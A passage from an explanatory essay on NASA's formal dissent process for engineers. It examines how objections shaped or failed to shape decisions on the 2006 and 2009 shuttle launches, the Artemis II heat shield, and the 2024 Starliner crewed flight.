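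That is a long time if the project is already building the tank, because its manager may proceed at risk while the dispute continues. In urgent cases, the two sides can present the dispute orally and write it up afterwards, provided every affected organisation is represented and the second level of management is warned in advance. A centre director can also ask for a faster hearing at headquarters. The dissenter cannot demand one and has to persuade the director that the matter is urgent.

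### Mediator, then guide

Hyde and colleagues describe two roles for technical authorities in a dissent. Before anyone files, the authority is supposed to mediate by looking for people who disagree with a decision, helping the project manager understand their reasons, and settling the dispute within the project if possible. Once someone has filed, the authority guides the dissenter through the process, makes sure the necessary data are ready on time, and sees that the outcome is properly documented.

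These roles conflict. A mediator succeeds when nobody files a dissent, while a dissenter may need a guide willing to help them take the dispute all the way to the Administrator. An authority who has spent weeks looking for a compromise may be reluctant to help someone who has rejected it. Mediation can also leave no record, so if the authority talks the analyst out of filing, the next people to use the tank might never learn that anyone had worried about the weld.

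Doing one job after the other makes the conflict easier to manage, and a person who already understands both sides is well placed to help them write a joint memo. The conflict is more serious when the authority is a party to the dispute, as in the tank example, where the project's chief engineer approved the waiver. Someone else should then guide the analyst. Ames makes this possible by offering several places to file, and by requiring the dissenter's consent before a technical authority passes the dissent to ordinary management or management passes it to a technical authority.

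In its 2016 safety message *Dissenting Opinions*, NASA also told project managers to seek out dissent and address it openly. This matters because the formal process starts only when someone asks for it, and the people with the most useful doubts may be the least willing to ask.

### Why NASA wants a decision

NASA engineers have a word, "churn", for disputes that go on without a resolution. Hyde and colleagues describe three kinds:

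- People strongly disagree about a technical issue but have not raised a formal dissent in time, or the threat of one is delaying the programme.
- The programme has accepted a risk, but the argument goes on because nobody has filed a dissent to force a resolution. This is the most common kind.
- Someone took a dissent as high as they thought necessary, lost, and still objects to the risk.

Churn wastes a project's time and can be dangerous. Engineers who keep complaining to one another may feel that they have raised the alarm when nobody with the power to act has had to answer them. Rocha's unsent e-mail is an extreme case, since no shuttle manager had to respond to it. A formal dissent would have required a decision and a reason for it. The formal process also protects managers from a colleague who hints at a dissent for months without making the case for one.

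The third kind is more troubling. Someone who has lost an appeal can still be right, and may later learn something new. If another test tank cracked, the analyst would be foolish to stay quiet just because a director had already ruled on the first one. Hyde and colleagues warn that good engineering is not churn, but a manager tired of the argument may struggle to tell the difference. The rules on formal dissent do not specify when new evidence should reopen a decision, and it would help if they did.

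### From "dissenting opinion" to "formal dissent"

Until 2020, NASA called a formal dissent a "dissenting opinion". Stephen Jurczyk, then the Associate Administrator, changed the name in a memo of 18 June (NASA, 2020). A small team from the agency's engineering, safety and medical offices had proposed the change, partly in response to an earlier review of technical authority. On 13 September 2018, NASA's leaders had approved a plan to act on that review, according to NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018).

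Jurczyk objected that the word "opinion" in the old name implied that a dissent might rest on something other than data. The new name probably does make a dissent harder to dismiss as one person's view. It also separates the formal process from the differences of opinion that projects deal with every day.

But the emphasis on data could lead managers to expect dissenters to prove a danger, which neither Boisjoly nor Rocha had the data to do. That would put the burden of proof back on the dissenter, where it was before both shuttle accidents. The rules require only a clear and sound rationale, and "we have never flown this cold and do not know whether the seal will work" is one. A technical authority who takes on the guide's job should be ready to defend that kind of argument.

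The team also wanted to let each centre settle its own dissents. NASA's leaders rejected this because it violated the principle that a dissenter can go all the way to the Administrator. The proposal would have been a serious loss for anyone in dispute with their own centre's leadership. Jurczyk accepted a weaker version, in which the centre's director can decide that a dissent needs a quick resolution and choose which level at headquarters should hear it. According to the explanatory slides, the aim is to prevent dissents from "lingering too long without a management decision".

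In the memo, Jurczyk also told centres to communicate every dissent at least two levels above the original decision, keep the lists of dissents, and explain the changes to their entire workforce.

### Retribution and fear

NASA forbids "suppression or retribution" against people who express different views, and Hyde and colleagues repeat the ban for formal dissent. However, the rulebook's section on dissent names no one to investigate retribution and sets no penalty for it. A dissenter whose manager punishes them has to turn to one of the separate channels, such as the Inspector General. The independent appraisals and funding that protect technical authorities may not protect an ordinary team member from their own boss.

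The NASA Safety Reporting System offers anonymity to people who are afraid of their managers, but it has drawbacks. *With a Planned Moon Launch, NASA Must Put Safety First*, a 2023 Scientific American opinion article by Matthew Beddingfield and George Leopold, describes an unnamed NASA safety engineer who warned a manager in 2015 about a possible fire risk at a launch pad. When nothing changed, the engineer reported it through the Safety Reporting System and to the Inspector General, and got only sharp criticism from the manager. Worried about retaliation, the engineer filed a complaint that eventually reached the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistleblower cases.

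The engineer complained that the reporting system gave little feedback and no way to discuss the concern with the people reviewing it. NASA had designed the system to protect anonymous reporters, so the agency had no formal way to talk to those willing to give their names. The engineer also said that protections against retaliation for safety disclosures had arrived only in 2022. This one person's account does not establish whether the launch pad was dangerous or whether NASA investigated. But the complaint about feedback would matter even if the engineer were wrong about the fire, because it concerns the system's design.

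A formal dissent avoids that problem, since the dissenter helps to write the case and must receive an answer. However, everyone involved knows who the dissenter is. NASA staff therefore have to choose between protecting their identity and being guaranteed a hearing, and formal dissent will be hardest to use for those who most fear their managers.

In July 2025, some staff tried to combine the two in *The Voyager Declaration*, a letter to the interim Administrator, Sean Duffy, about budget and staff cuts. They wrote that it "constitutes our Formal Dissent" and quoted the rulebook's definition. Among their objections was any change in technical authority made for reasons other than safety and mission assurance. NNPA's *“Voyager Declaration” Warns NASA Missions at Risk from Budget Ax* counted 131 named signatories and 156 anonymous ones, who cited fear of retaliation.

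The letter fits the definition of a formal dissent better than it fits the procedure. Its signatories argued that they could write directly to Duffy because the issues were agency-wide and he was the last step in the chain of technical authority. But they had not written a joint account of the facts with the officials who supported the cuts, and it is hard to see how 156 anonymous people could have done so. NNPA reported a reply from NASA's press secretary, who described the reductions as "designed to protect safety-critical roles" and said that NASA would never compromise on safety. That reply falls short of the documented decision that a formal dissent requires.

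The letter concerned national policy, and many of its signatories had more to fear from the administration than from a project manager. Their anonymity suggests that a written ban on retribution does not reassure people who distrust the officials who enforce it. It is weak evidence about how safe an engineer would feel raising an objection about a tank.

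## Has dissent changed NASA's launch decisions?

Objections from engineers and safety officials have delayed at least one NASA launch since the Columbia accident, but NASA has also flown despite them. In 2006 the Administrator overruled NASA's chief engineer and safety chief to launch a shuttle. In 2009 NASA delayed a shuttle launch for several weeks because technical staff doubted the case for flying. In 2026 it sent four astronauts around the Moon with a heat shield that some former NASA experts considered unsafe. All three crews came home safely, but that does not prove NASA was right each time.

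### The 2005 minority report

Before the shuttle returned to service, an outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, assessed NASA's work on the Columbia Board's recommendations. Seven members worried that judging the recommendations one at a time made NASA look better than it was, so they added their own observations to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They accepted that the improvements were real and often significant, but thought NASA's leaders had missed chances to change the behaviour that outside reviewers had criticised for years.

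One of their examples came from a design review in February 2005, where a senior programme manager said that items did not need certification to fly and that "we can even get waivers for the safety cert if need be". Nobody objected, although the speaker was not the most senior person present.

The seven also saw the programme avoiding waivers in other ways. It was reluctant to add more because reviewers had so often criticised it for having too many. The external tank project therefore planned to list gaps in the tank's certification in a "Verification Limitations Document", which it said would remove the need for waivers. A project that records gaps this way never has to ask a technical authority for a waiver.

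NASA was also building more than 20 new computer models to assess risk. To judge the danger from foam, engineers had to estimate what would break off, where it would fly and what damage it would do. Errors in each model carried over into the next. Ralph Roe of the NASA Engineering and Safety Center formally asked for a pause to evaluate the finished models. According to Crippen and colleagues, NASA ignored the request, although the Center and others later did limited reviews.

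The seven members wrote before the shuttle's next flight and the 2007 rules on technical authority, so they were describing an early stage of the reforms. They did not study formal dissent itself, but Roe's experience suggests that two years after the accident, an independent technical body could still struggle to get an answer.

### Two votes against launching Discovery

When Discovery made that next flight in July 2005, a one-pound (450 g) piece of foam broke off its external tank. It came from a PAL ramp, one of two long ridges of foam that shielded pipes and cables from the rushing air. Wayne Hale, who had tried to get pictures of Columbia and now managed the shuttle programme, decided to remove both ridges before Discovery's next mission, STS-121.

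Engineers then worried about the ice-frost ramps, smaller lumps of foam over the 37 metal fittings that held the pipes and cables in place. They had found cracks under this foam and could not explain why larger pieces had not already come off. The largest piece known to have come off an ice-frost ramp weighed about 0.09 pounds (40 g), as Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*. The piece that destroyed Columbia weighed 1.67 pounds (760 g). But in models, an ice-frost ramp could shed up to 0.2 pounds (90 g) of foam, enough for catastrophic damage if it struck the worst place at the worst moment. NASA had tried a new ramp design, but it failed in the wind tunnel.

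The programme classed the hazard as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that it expected the foam to cause a catastrophe over about 100 flights. No shuttle had flown with a system in that category. Hale agreed with the rating and said a programme manager should not accept that risk alone. He told CBS that he mainly wanted to bring the issue to senior officials' attention (Harwood, 2006, *Hale says no pressure due to 2010 shuttle deadline*).

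At the flight readiness review that ended on 17 June 2006, every board member voted to fly except chief engineer Chris Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor, who had deferred to shuttle management over the Columbia pictures. Both voted "no-go" because they wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first, but Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch.

Griffin explained why at a press conference transcribed in SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006). He doubted that the hazard was "probable", since the shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps and they had caused neither of its two losses. If the ramps had a 1% chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, the chance of a disaster within 100 flights would be 63%, which fits the engineers' label of "probable". But there would also be about a one in three chance of 114 flights without such a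 disaster, so the ramps' record could not rule out the risk that the engineers feared. Over the 16 flights Griffin had in mind, a 1% risk per flight adds up to about 15%, which is not "probable" but is still high.

The record also came from tanks that had PAL ramps. Engineers had checked whether removing the PAL ramps would change the airflow over the ice-frost ramps and expected nothing unusual. Griffin admitted that the models predicted more trouble than NASA had seen, and he called the mismatch a "red flag" that the agency did not understand the foam well enough.

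His stronger argument was that the foam threatened the vehicle but not the crew. A strike would not stop Discovery from reaching orbit, where the astronauts could inspect the damage and perhaps repair it. If they could not repair it, they could wait on the International Space Station for rescue. The shuttle Atlantis could launch about 41 days after a call for help, which managers would make no later than the tenth day of the flight. The station could support everyone for about 82 days, leaving a margin of roughly a month. Griffin said he would have had to think harder about flying a crew without these options.

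The rescue plan had a weakness, because Atlantis would have flown with the same kind of ramps. O'Connor acknowledged that NASA would have no time to change them and would have to discuss the risk again.

Griffin also considered the schedule. NASA planned to retire the shuttle in 2010 and needed it to finish the space station. He would rather risk a vehicle in 2006 than delay and perhaps have to rush through six flights in the final year. If NASA lost another shuttle, he said, he would move to shut the programme down. He did not expect Scolese and O'Connor to weigh the schedule years ahead, because their job was to judge this flight.

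Neither man tried to stop the launch. In *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*, O'Connor and Scolese (2006) said they believed the crew could return safely. Each wrote by hand on the certificate of flight readiness that he was no-go but did not object to NASA proceeding. O'Connor told reporters that an appeal would have gone to Griffin, who had sat through the review and formally accepted the risk before they signed. O'Connor thought the programme should not take the risk but that an Administrator who understood it could, so he saw no reason to "lie down in the flame trench" or resign.

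The two votes did not change the launch date. Neither man had a veto, and Griffin went ahead because, in his words, "Advisors advise". But the votes helped bring the decision to the top of the agency, which Thiokol's objections never reached before the Challenger launch, and they forced Griffin to defend his decision in public.

Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely, but Charles Camarda, an astronaut on the 2005 flight, has since called the July flight a near miss. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Camarda (2026) wrote that foam from the ice-frost ramps just missed the left wing, and that NASA's simulations before the flight had put the chance of losing a crew because of the ramps at about 1 in 100.

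### A broken valve and a month of reviews

Discovery was again waiting to fly, on mission STS-119, when technicians found a broken valve in another shuttle, Endeavour. Each shuttle had three of these valves, which regulated the hydrogen gas that kept the external tank pressurised. An X-ray on 19 December 2008 showed a problem, and inspectors found that a fragment had broken off during Endeavour's flight the month before. It was the first such failure in flight, according to *Getting to Yes* (2013), a case study from NASA's training academy, APPEL. NASA owned only twelve flight-certified valves, and nobody had made any for years.

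Engineers needed to know what would happen if a fragment hit the first right-angle bend in Discovery's pipes at high speed. At the first flight readiness review, on 3 February 2009, the engineering and safety organisations thought that significant work remained. NASA postponed the launch to 19 February at the earliest so that the programme could develop its case for flying (Bergin, 2009, *Understanding the threats*). The date later slipped to 27 February. Test results, some of them negative, were still arriving the day before the second review, according to Bergin (2009, *STS-119 FRR touch and go for approving launch date*).

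At that review, on 20 February, the shuttle programme recommended accepting the risk, flying with the valves already installed, and doing more tests and modelling after the mission. *STS-119* (2009), an article on the NASASpaceflight website, reports that several participants had come intending to record their dissent. *Shuttle launch put on hold* (Harwood, 2009) reports that the meeting lasted 13 hours without reaching a consensus, so senior managers declined to set a launch date. Bill Gerstenmaier, who chaired the review, said NASA needed a better understanding before it flew.

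NASA used the time to fit three replacement valves and screen them for cracks with eddy currents, small electric currents that flow differently around a flaw in metal. By early March, managers were confident that the new valves had no cracks (Bergin, 2009, *PRCB boosts FRR opportunity to approve March launch for STS-119*). A third review cleared the flight, and Discovery launched on 15 March and returned safely.

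This is the clearest of the three cases in which objections changed a decision. The programme wanted to fly, but its evidence was inconclusive, so NASA waited. The burden of proof was on the people who wanted to fly, whereas the night before the Challenger launch it had been on the objectors.

The objectors also had a practical alternative, which was to wait a few more weeks for test data and better-inspected valves. In 2006, by contrast, NASA had no ramp design it trusted more than the old one. The formal appeal process may have mattered mainly as a threat, since the managers postponed the launch without anyone having to appeal to the Administrator.

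How NASA ran its reviews probably helped too. NASA APPEL's *From the Director* (2013) describes leaders pausing after each critical part of the STS-119 review, looking around the room for comments, and asking everyone at the central table for their view. This gave people who might never have filed a formal dissent an easier way to raise a doubt.

### The Artemis II heat shield

Orion, the capsule that carries Artemis crews, has a heat shield with an outer layer of Avcoat, a material that should char and wear away evenly as the capsule returns through the atmosphere. On Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, chunks of Avcoat broke off instead. NASA's inspector general reported damage in more than 100 places and warned of significant risks to a crew (*NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit*, 2024).

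The Apollo capsules also used Avcoat, but in a honeycomb of more than 360,000 small cells. Orion's shield had just under 200 large blocks, according to Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*. NASA switched to blocks largely because they were easier to make.

NASA's investigators concluded that gas had built up inside the Avcoat, the heat shield material, because it was not permeable enough to let the gas escape. On Artemis I, Orion had made a "skip" entry, dipping into the atmosphere and rising again before its final descent, which gave the gas time to accumulate. About 6% of the Artemis I shield was permeable, and that part did not crack. Wattles reports in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* that the Artemis II shield had no permeable areas. NASA had installed it before Artemis I flew, and replacing it would have meant a long delay. The agency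 decided to keep the shield and change the flight path, with a lower skip and a steeper descent.

Camarda, who had spent two decades as a NASA research scientist before becoming an astronaut, thought the new path was not enough to make the flight safe. His main technical objections were:

- NASA's Crack Indication Tool could predict when a crack might start, but not how it would grow or when a chunk would break off. Engineers had calibrated it on flat samples only 4 to 6 inches (10 to 15 cm) across.
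- Permeability could vary by a factor of 1,000 or more within a single block, which made it almost impossible to calculate the gas pressure accurately.
- Some 40–45% of the medium and large chunks had come off Artemis I in the first four minutes of heating. Camarda concluded that changing the skip would do little to prevent the damage.

Two other experts shared his concern about the heat shield. Dan Rasky, a heat shield specialist who had worked at NASA for more than 30 years, told CNN that a shield losing big chunks was close to failing outright. Ed Pope, a materials expert who runs a defence technology company, told Scientific American that the chance of the shield failing was between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. Camarda also objected that NASA had not first tried the new path on an uncrewed flight.

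NASA answered that it had tested Avcoat extensively in laboratories and that changing how it made the blocks would introduce new uncertainties. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the independent team that reviewed the investigation, conceded that the tool could not predict crack growth. But the tool had matched laboratory tests and reproduced the conditions that cracked the Artemis I shield, which helped persuade him that the crew would be safe. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigation, still called the risk moderate, not low, but he pointed to the composite structure beneath the Avcoat, which had briefly survived re-entry temperatures in tests.

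NASA had less room for error than in 2006 because nobody could have rescued the crew if the shield had failed. In 2006, Griffin could rely on the space station as a refuge, but a capsule returning from the Moon has to come straight through the atmosphere. The composite layer might have given some protection, but NASA had not designed it as a backup.

Administrator Jared Isaacman met with Camarda, Olivas and others about the shield on 8 January 2026. He told a television station that he had called the meeting to gauge dissenting opinions. According to Camarda, Isaacman opened it by declaring that the decision to fly was final, and Camarda was not allowed to present his case. The meeting persuaded Olivas, who had arrived with serious doubts, but if Camarda's account is right, it had little chance of changing NASA's decision.

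Camarda also wrote that, after a 2014 test flight with a honeycomb shield, engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center filed a dissenting opinion against the switch to blocks, and that the programme's leaders dismissed it. If he is right, the formal process recorded a warning years before the design caused trouble. He does not say how far the engineers appealed or what answer they received.

At the flight readiness review in March 2026, Amit Kshatriya, NASA's Associate Administrator, asked for any concerns or disagreements (KWBU, 2026). John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said they had allowed some quiet time for people to speak up and nobody had dissented. The vote to fly was unanimous (Wattles, *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*). Honeycutt declined to give the odds of losing the crew, so outsiders had no official figure to compare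 with Pope's.

The best-known critics had no vote. Camarda had left NASA in 2019, Pope had taken no part in the investigation, and Rasky retired at the end of 2025. Camarda wrote that Rasky would appear on television only after retiring, and that current employees were afraid to contradict the programme. Some employees may have kept quiet out of fear. But Olivas and Scotti spoke openly about the shield's flaws and still supported the flight, so at least some of the agreement was probably sincere.

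Artemis II launched on 1 April and splashed down on 10 April. In its initial assessment, NASA (2026) found that the heat shield had lost much less charred material than on Artemis I, in fewer and smaller pieces, and had behaved as expected from laboratory tests. The agency planned to take samples and X-ray the inside of the shield over the summer.

### Judging a decision by its outcome

A safe landing is weak evidence about a risk that everyone expected to be fairly small. Suppose that before Artemis II someone thought Pope's worst figure, a 1 in 5 chance of failure, was as likely to be right as 1 in 1,000, a number invented for this example because NASA gave none. The crew's return should lower that person's confidence in Pope's figure only from 50% to about 44%. If they had started with his more optimistic 1 in 50, their confidence would barely change.

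Camarda himself expected the crew to come home. He told CNN his greatest fear was that a safe flight would convince NASA's leaders that their way of making decisions was sound. Olivas disagreed with him about the launch but shared this worry, and said people can mistake being lucky for being good. That mistake is part of what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

The condition of the heat shield is better evidence than the landing. The crew might have been just as safe if the shield had come back as badly damaged as the one on Artemis I, but NASA's explanation would have looked much worse. NASA had predicted that the new path would reduce the damage, and Camarda had predicted that it would make little difference. The initial findings support NASA's prediction. Camarda could still be right that NASA's engineers did not understand the cracking well enough before the flight to know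 their margin of safety.

The same problem applies to objections that succeed. Discovery might have flown safely with its old valves in February 2009, but NASA replaced them, so nobody can know whether the delay was necessary.

It is fairer to judge each decision by what NASA knew at the time, whether it gave objectors a proper hearing, and what it could have done if they were right. Griffin's 2006 decision is quite defensible, even though Discovery had a near miss, because he had heard both objectors out and had a plan to save the crew. The Artemis II decision is harder to defend because, although NASA had a plausible explanation for the damage and tests to support it, it had no way to rescue the crew and had not tried the new reentry path without a crew aboard.

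Three well-known launches also cannot show how often dissent works. A manager who expects the chief engineer to refuse may fix a problem before the review, leaving no vote or appeal to count. An engineer who expects to lose may never speak. Either way, the review is unanimous, as it was for Artemis II. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would need the centres' lists of formal dissents, along with records of what projects changed before their reviews and why.

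## What did the Starliner flight show about the system's limits?

In June 2024 NASA launched two astronauts to the International Space Station in Boeing's Starliner capsule, which had lost thrusters on both of its earlier test flights. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station. NASA argued for eleven weeks about how to bring the crew home, then landed Starliner empty and gave the astronauts seats on a SpaceX capsule. Technical objections seem to have influenced the return decision more than the launch decision.

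Investigators later interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, and NASA published the results, which give unusually good evidence of how people argued over this flight.

### Launching with a known thruster problem

NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to develop two different crew capsules, so that it would still have one if it had to ground the other. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), the contracts fixed the price at $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX. SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried astronauts in 2020, and by 2024 it was flying them routinely.

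Starliner's thrusters worried engineers before it ever flew. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that early tests showed they might get hotter than the limits of their qualification, the testing that establishes what conditions a part can withstand. Isaacman, in *Message from Jared Isaacman*, a letter to NASA's staff in February 2026, listed what happened next:

- **December 2019, no crew:** A clock error made the capsule fire its thrusters far too much. It lost the use of ten of them and never reached the station.
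- **August 2021, on the launch pad:** Thirteen of 24 propellant valves stuck shut, and the flight slipped by months.
- **May 2022, no crew:** Starliner reached the station but lost three thrusters at the rear of its service module, the section that carries most of its propulsion.

Isaacman wrote that the investigators often fixed only the immediate cause or accepted the problem as an unexplained anomaly. Some of the diagnoses were wrong. After the 2019 flight, a joint NASA-Boeing review had also found organisational problems, and NASA reported that Boeing planned to strengthen its engineering board and testing.

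NASA then accepted the risk of thruster trouble on the crewed flight. The investigators concluded that it had misjudged how serious the heat problem was and had not resolved it. They also found that Starliner's propulsion did not meet NASA's requirement to tolerate two failures during the burn that brings the capsule out of orbit. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) notes that this flaw dated from early in the design but that nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch.

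Another requirement set how many failures the thrusters on the crew module, where the astronauts sit, had to tolerate, and NASA waived it. In its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel wrote that it could not tell how NASA had decided to do so, apparently without the flight or test data to justify it.

If the programme followed NASA's concurrence rules, the technical authorities agreed to fly with the thruster risk, based on a justification that investigators later found inadequate. Otherwise, the authorities lost their say over a risk to the crew's lives. The first possibility is in some ways more worrying, because it would mean the authorities could have refused but did not see enough reason to.

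Shortly before launch, engineers were also studying a small helium leak in the service module. NASA scheduled an extra readiness review for 29 May to go over that work, according to its *Starliner Lands in New Mexico*. Starliner launched on 5 June with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard.

### Five thrusters near the station

The next day, five of the service module's 28 thrusters failed during the approach, according to Payload's *NASA agency failed Starliner astronauts*. Starliner could no longer move forwards, and its control of pitch and yaw was weaker. Wilmore flew the capsule by hand within 250 metres of the station while the team test-fired the failed thrusters. Four worked again, and Starliner docked.

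The investigators praised the decision to keep trying to dock. Backing away or returning directly to Earth might have made the thruster problems worse and put the crew in greater danger. But Isaacman wrote that the mission could have ended very differently if the thrusters had not recovered.

The flight was supposed to last eight to 14 days. Once the crew was safe on the station, NASA and Boeing had time to investigate, and they tested thrusters at White Sands in New Mexico. The tests showed that a Teflon part swelled when it got hot and blocked the flow of propellant. Engineers could not determine how much use would cause this, and Starliner needed the same thrusters to hold it steady during its deorbit burn. Seven of the service module's eight helium manifolds also leaked during the mission.

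### "Pushing a rock uphill"

Boeing and NASA's Commercial Crew Program, the office that managed both capsule contracts, seemed ready to bring the crew home in Starliner. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes the investigators as saying that this left the technical authorities, the space station staff and the flight operations staff feeling that the programme undervalued or ignored their input.

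One interviewee recalled people asking "Why bother?", because the man in charge was driving towards one outcome. Another said that opposing positions felt like "pushing a rock uphill". The investigators gave several reasons why people felt this way. Many thought the leaders had made up their minds before hearing every view. Strong personalities in the programme and at Boeing presented data so optimistically that some listeners took it for lobbying. Some interviewees also suspected that managers who had worked on the shuttle were accepting the risk of the return out of habit. Shuttle managers had often had to accept that risk because the crew had no refuge and no other way home, whereas Wilmore and Williams had a refuge and another way home.

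The meetings made objecting tiring. They had no published agenda, and people felt they had to attend every one in case the crew's return was decided there. Technical teams said they had too little time between meetings to study the data. Several interviewees brought up unprofessional behaviour without being asked, and one described yelling. These conditions were probably harder on the objectors, who had to keep coming back to ask for more analysis, than on people who thought they already had enough.

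They did get more analysis, but the investigators wrote that ensuring it took a "governance intervention." The safety panel described what might be an example. After a Boeing-led mission management meeting assessed the data, a NASA-led control board asked for further work. The panel found the relationship between the two bodies ambiguous.

By August there were rumours of formal dissents. According to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024), NASA officials said at a mid-month briefing that there was nothing to dissent from because there was no consensus yet about what to do. Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, said that when he and his colleagues asked people whether they had enough data for a good decision, most wanted a little more work. The officials' answer explained why a dissent would have been premature, but it did not rule out that someone had tried to file one.

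The Starliner case also exposes a gap in the rule that a formal dissent must follow a decision, since for most of the summer nobody had made the main decision. An engineer could perhaps have dissented from a smaller one along the way, such as a decision to end a series of tests. Otherwise, the right to a documented answer was of little use while opinions were forming, and objectors depended on whoever was running the meetings.

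NASA decided on 24 August to land Starliner without its crew. Officials said the decision was unanimous, so it is unlikely that anyone dissented. Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, described the discussions as tense and technical, without yelling. His description seems to conflict with the interviews, unless he was describing different meetings.

Starliner landed on target in New Mexico on 7 September. On the way down, a thruster on the crew module failed, leaving only one that could do the same job. If that one had failed too, a crew would have died. The safety panel thought this confirmed that NASA was right to fly Starliner back without a crew. The landing also showed that the astronauts would have survived, so the outcome isn't what made the decision right. The failed thruster was a different type from the ones everyone had been studying, which suggests that NASA knew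 even less about Starliner's propulsion than it had realised. Wilmore and Williams came home on a Crew Dragon in March 2025.

### Three root causes and 41 months

NASA first let the Commercial Crew Program investigate itself, then chartered an independent team in February 2025. Isaacman released the team's report on 19 February 2026 with some parts blacked out. He had flown twice on SpaceX's Crew Dragon and was criticising decisions made under an earlier Administrator, but the team had finished the report in November, before he took office in December. The team made 61 formal recommendations to follow before Starliner carries another crew, according to Michigan Public (2026).

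The investigators named three root causes, all of them organisational:

- NASA took a hands-off approach to the contract and learned too little about Starliner as Boeing developed it.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate and it did not supervise its subcontractors closely enough, so some hardware flew without proper qualification.
- The Commercial Crew Program put the success of its two providers ahead of technical rigour.

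The first limit applies to any technical authority that judges someone else's product. Its engineers can refuse to waive a requirement only if they know that the product doesn't meet it. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, the safety panel later concluded that fixed-price service contracts had affected how Starliner's engineering was staffed and checked, and had reduced openness. NASA was paying for rides on a spacecraft that did not yet work. That may help explain why nobody at NASA noticed the flaw in the deorbit system for years.

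Schedule pressure made it harder to learn more. For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch. Isaacman counted more than thirty scheduled launch attempts. When a launch always seems a few months away, a year-long thruster test looks like an unreasonable delay, even if the launch then slips by a year for other reasons. The investigators found that being so close to launch for so long had restricted the work to reduce risk, exhausted people and damaged trust.

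The interviews are limited evidence. They took place months after NASA had sided with the cautious view, and people who had argued for that view may have remembered the resistance as stronger than it was. Accounts of the report often attribute a complaint to "some" interviewees, which could mean a handful of the 66. But the investigators also had survey data, in which staff also rated the teamwork and organisation poorly.

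### Did critics have to prove Starliner unsafe?

Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof before the Challenger launch. That burden would have favoured flying Starliner too, because nobody could put a number on the chance of more thruster failures.

In January 2025, before the independent investigation began, the safety panel had written the opposite, that NASA presumed risk and demanded proof that the mission was safe. It also thought the technical authorities had "an appropriate voice in the process".

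Both accounts could be accurate if the burden of proof changed as the question moved up the agency. Panel members had sat in on flight readiness reviews and spoken with senior leaders, while the harshest interviews were about the mission management meetings. Senior leaders do seem to have put the burden on the people who wanted to fly. Ken Bowersox, who headed NASA's space operations, explained the August decision by saying "we just don't know how much we can use the thrusters" before running into trouble.

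Senior leaders can apply a sound standard only to the objections that reach them. Someone who was told in July to prove that the capsule was dangerous might have given up before reaching the leaders who would have asked Boeing to prove that it was safe.

### The mishap nobody declared

NASA's rules call for it to declare a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" after a serious failure. It declared a close call after the uncrewed flight in 2019. It declared neither in 2024, after a capsule carrying two people temporarily lost full control near the space station. Isaacman wrote that concern for Starliner's reputation had influenced that choice.

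The safety panel's report on 2025, quoted in SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, found that the failure to declare a mishap had left staff at NASA and Boeing confused about who could make decisions and who owned the risk. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said discussions had gone on for months "with uncertainty at many junctures about who was the real decision-maker", according to ISS Tracker's *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans*. He thought a declaration soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had authority.

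That confusion would also have made formal dissent harder. The Commercial Crew Program, the station programme and Boeing had overlapping roles, so a dissenter might have struggled to tell who had made a decision and who outranked the decision-maker.

A declaration would not have solved everything, since the investigation that followed NASA's close call in 2019 still missed the underlying thruster problem. The uncertainty about authority also began before the docking. Before the launch, the panel asked NASA's leaders whether decisions about risk might shift to the contractor, and they assured it that everyone understood their responsibilities.

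In February 2026 NASA classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which covers any accident that costs at least $2 million, the loss of a crewed craft, or an unexpected departure from controlled flight. Starliner's costs were about $200 million. The losses of Challenger and Columbia were also Type A mishaps, but so was a recent accident in which a research plane landed without its wheels down and nobody was hurt. The classification puts the flight in NASA's mishap records, where engineers on later programmes can find it.

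### Did the system fail or work?

There is a good case that NASA's checks failed because it wanted a second provider so badly. NASA admitted that this goal influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission. Isaacman wrote that witnesses routinely believed the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. An agency seldom has a reason to exaggerate its own faults, although a new Administrator might.

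But NASA wanted two capsules partly for safety, so that a fault in one would not leave it without a way to carry crews. Wilmore and Williams got home because it had two. The safety goal may have made the pressure harder to resist than an ordinary deadline, because people pushing for Starliner could honestly believe they were making astronauts safer in the long run. The mistake was letting the value of a second capsule affect the judgement of whether Starliner was ready.

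The argument that the system worked rests on how NASA decided to bring the crew home. The technical authorities and others wanted more data, and NASA collected it. When the data did not settle the question, NASA chose the safer vehicle, Crew Dragon, even though this considerably embarrassed Boeing and NASA itself. The safety panel had wondered early on whether NASA would seriously consider that option.

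That decision had unusual advantages. The station had room for two more people, and its managers had kept SpaceX spacesuits aboard for emergencies. Starliner had already met the test objectives that needed a crew, so the programme lost less by flying it home empty. The main drawbacks were that Wilmore and Williams spent several more months in space and two other astronauts lost their seats on the next Crew Dragon. Before the launch, the only alternative to flying was another delay, after more than thirty scheduled attempts.

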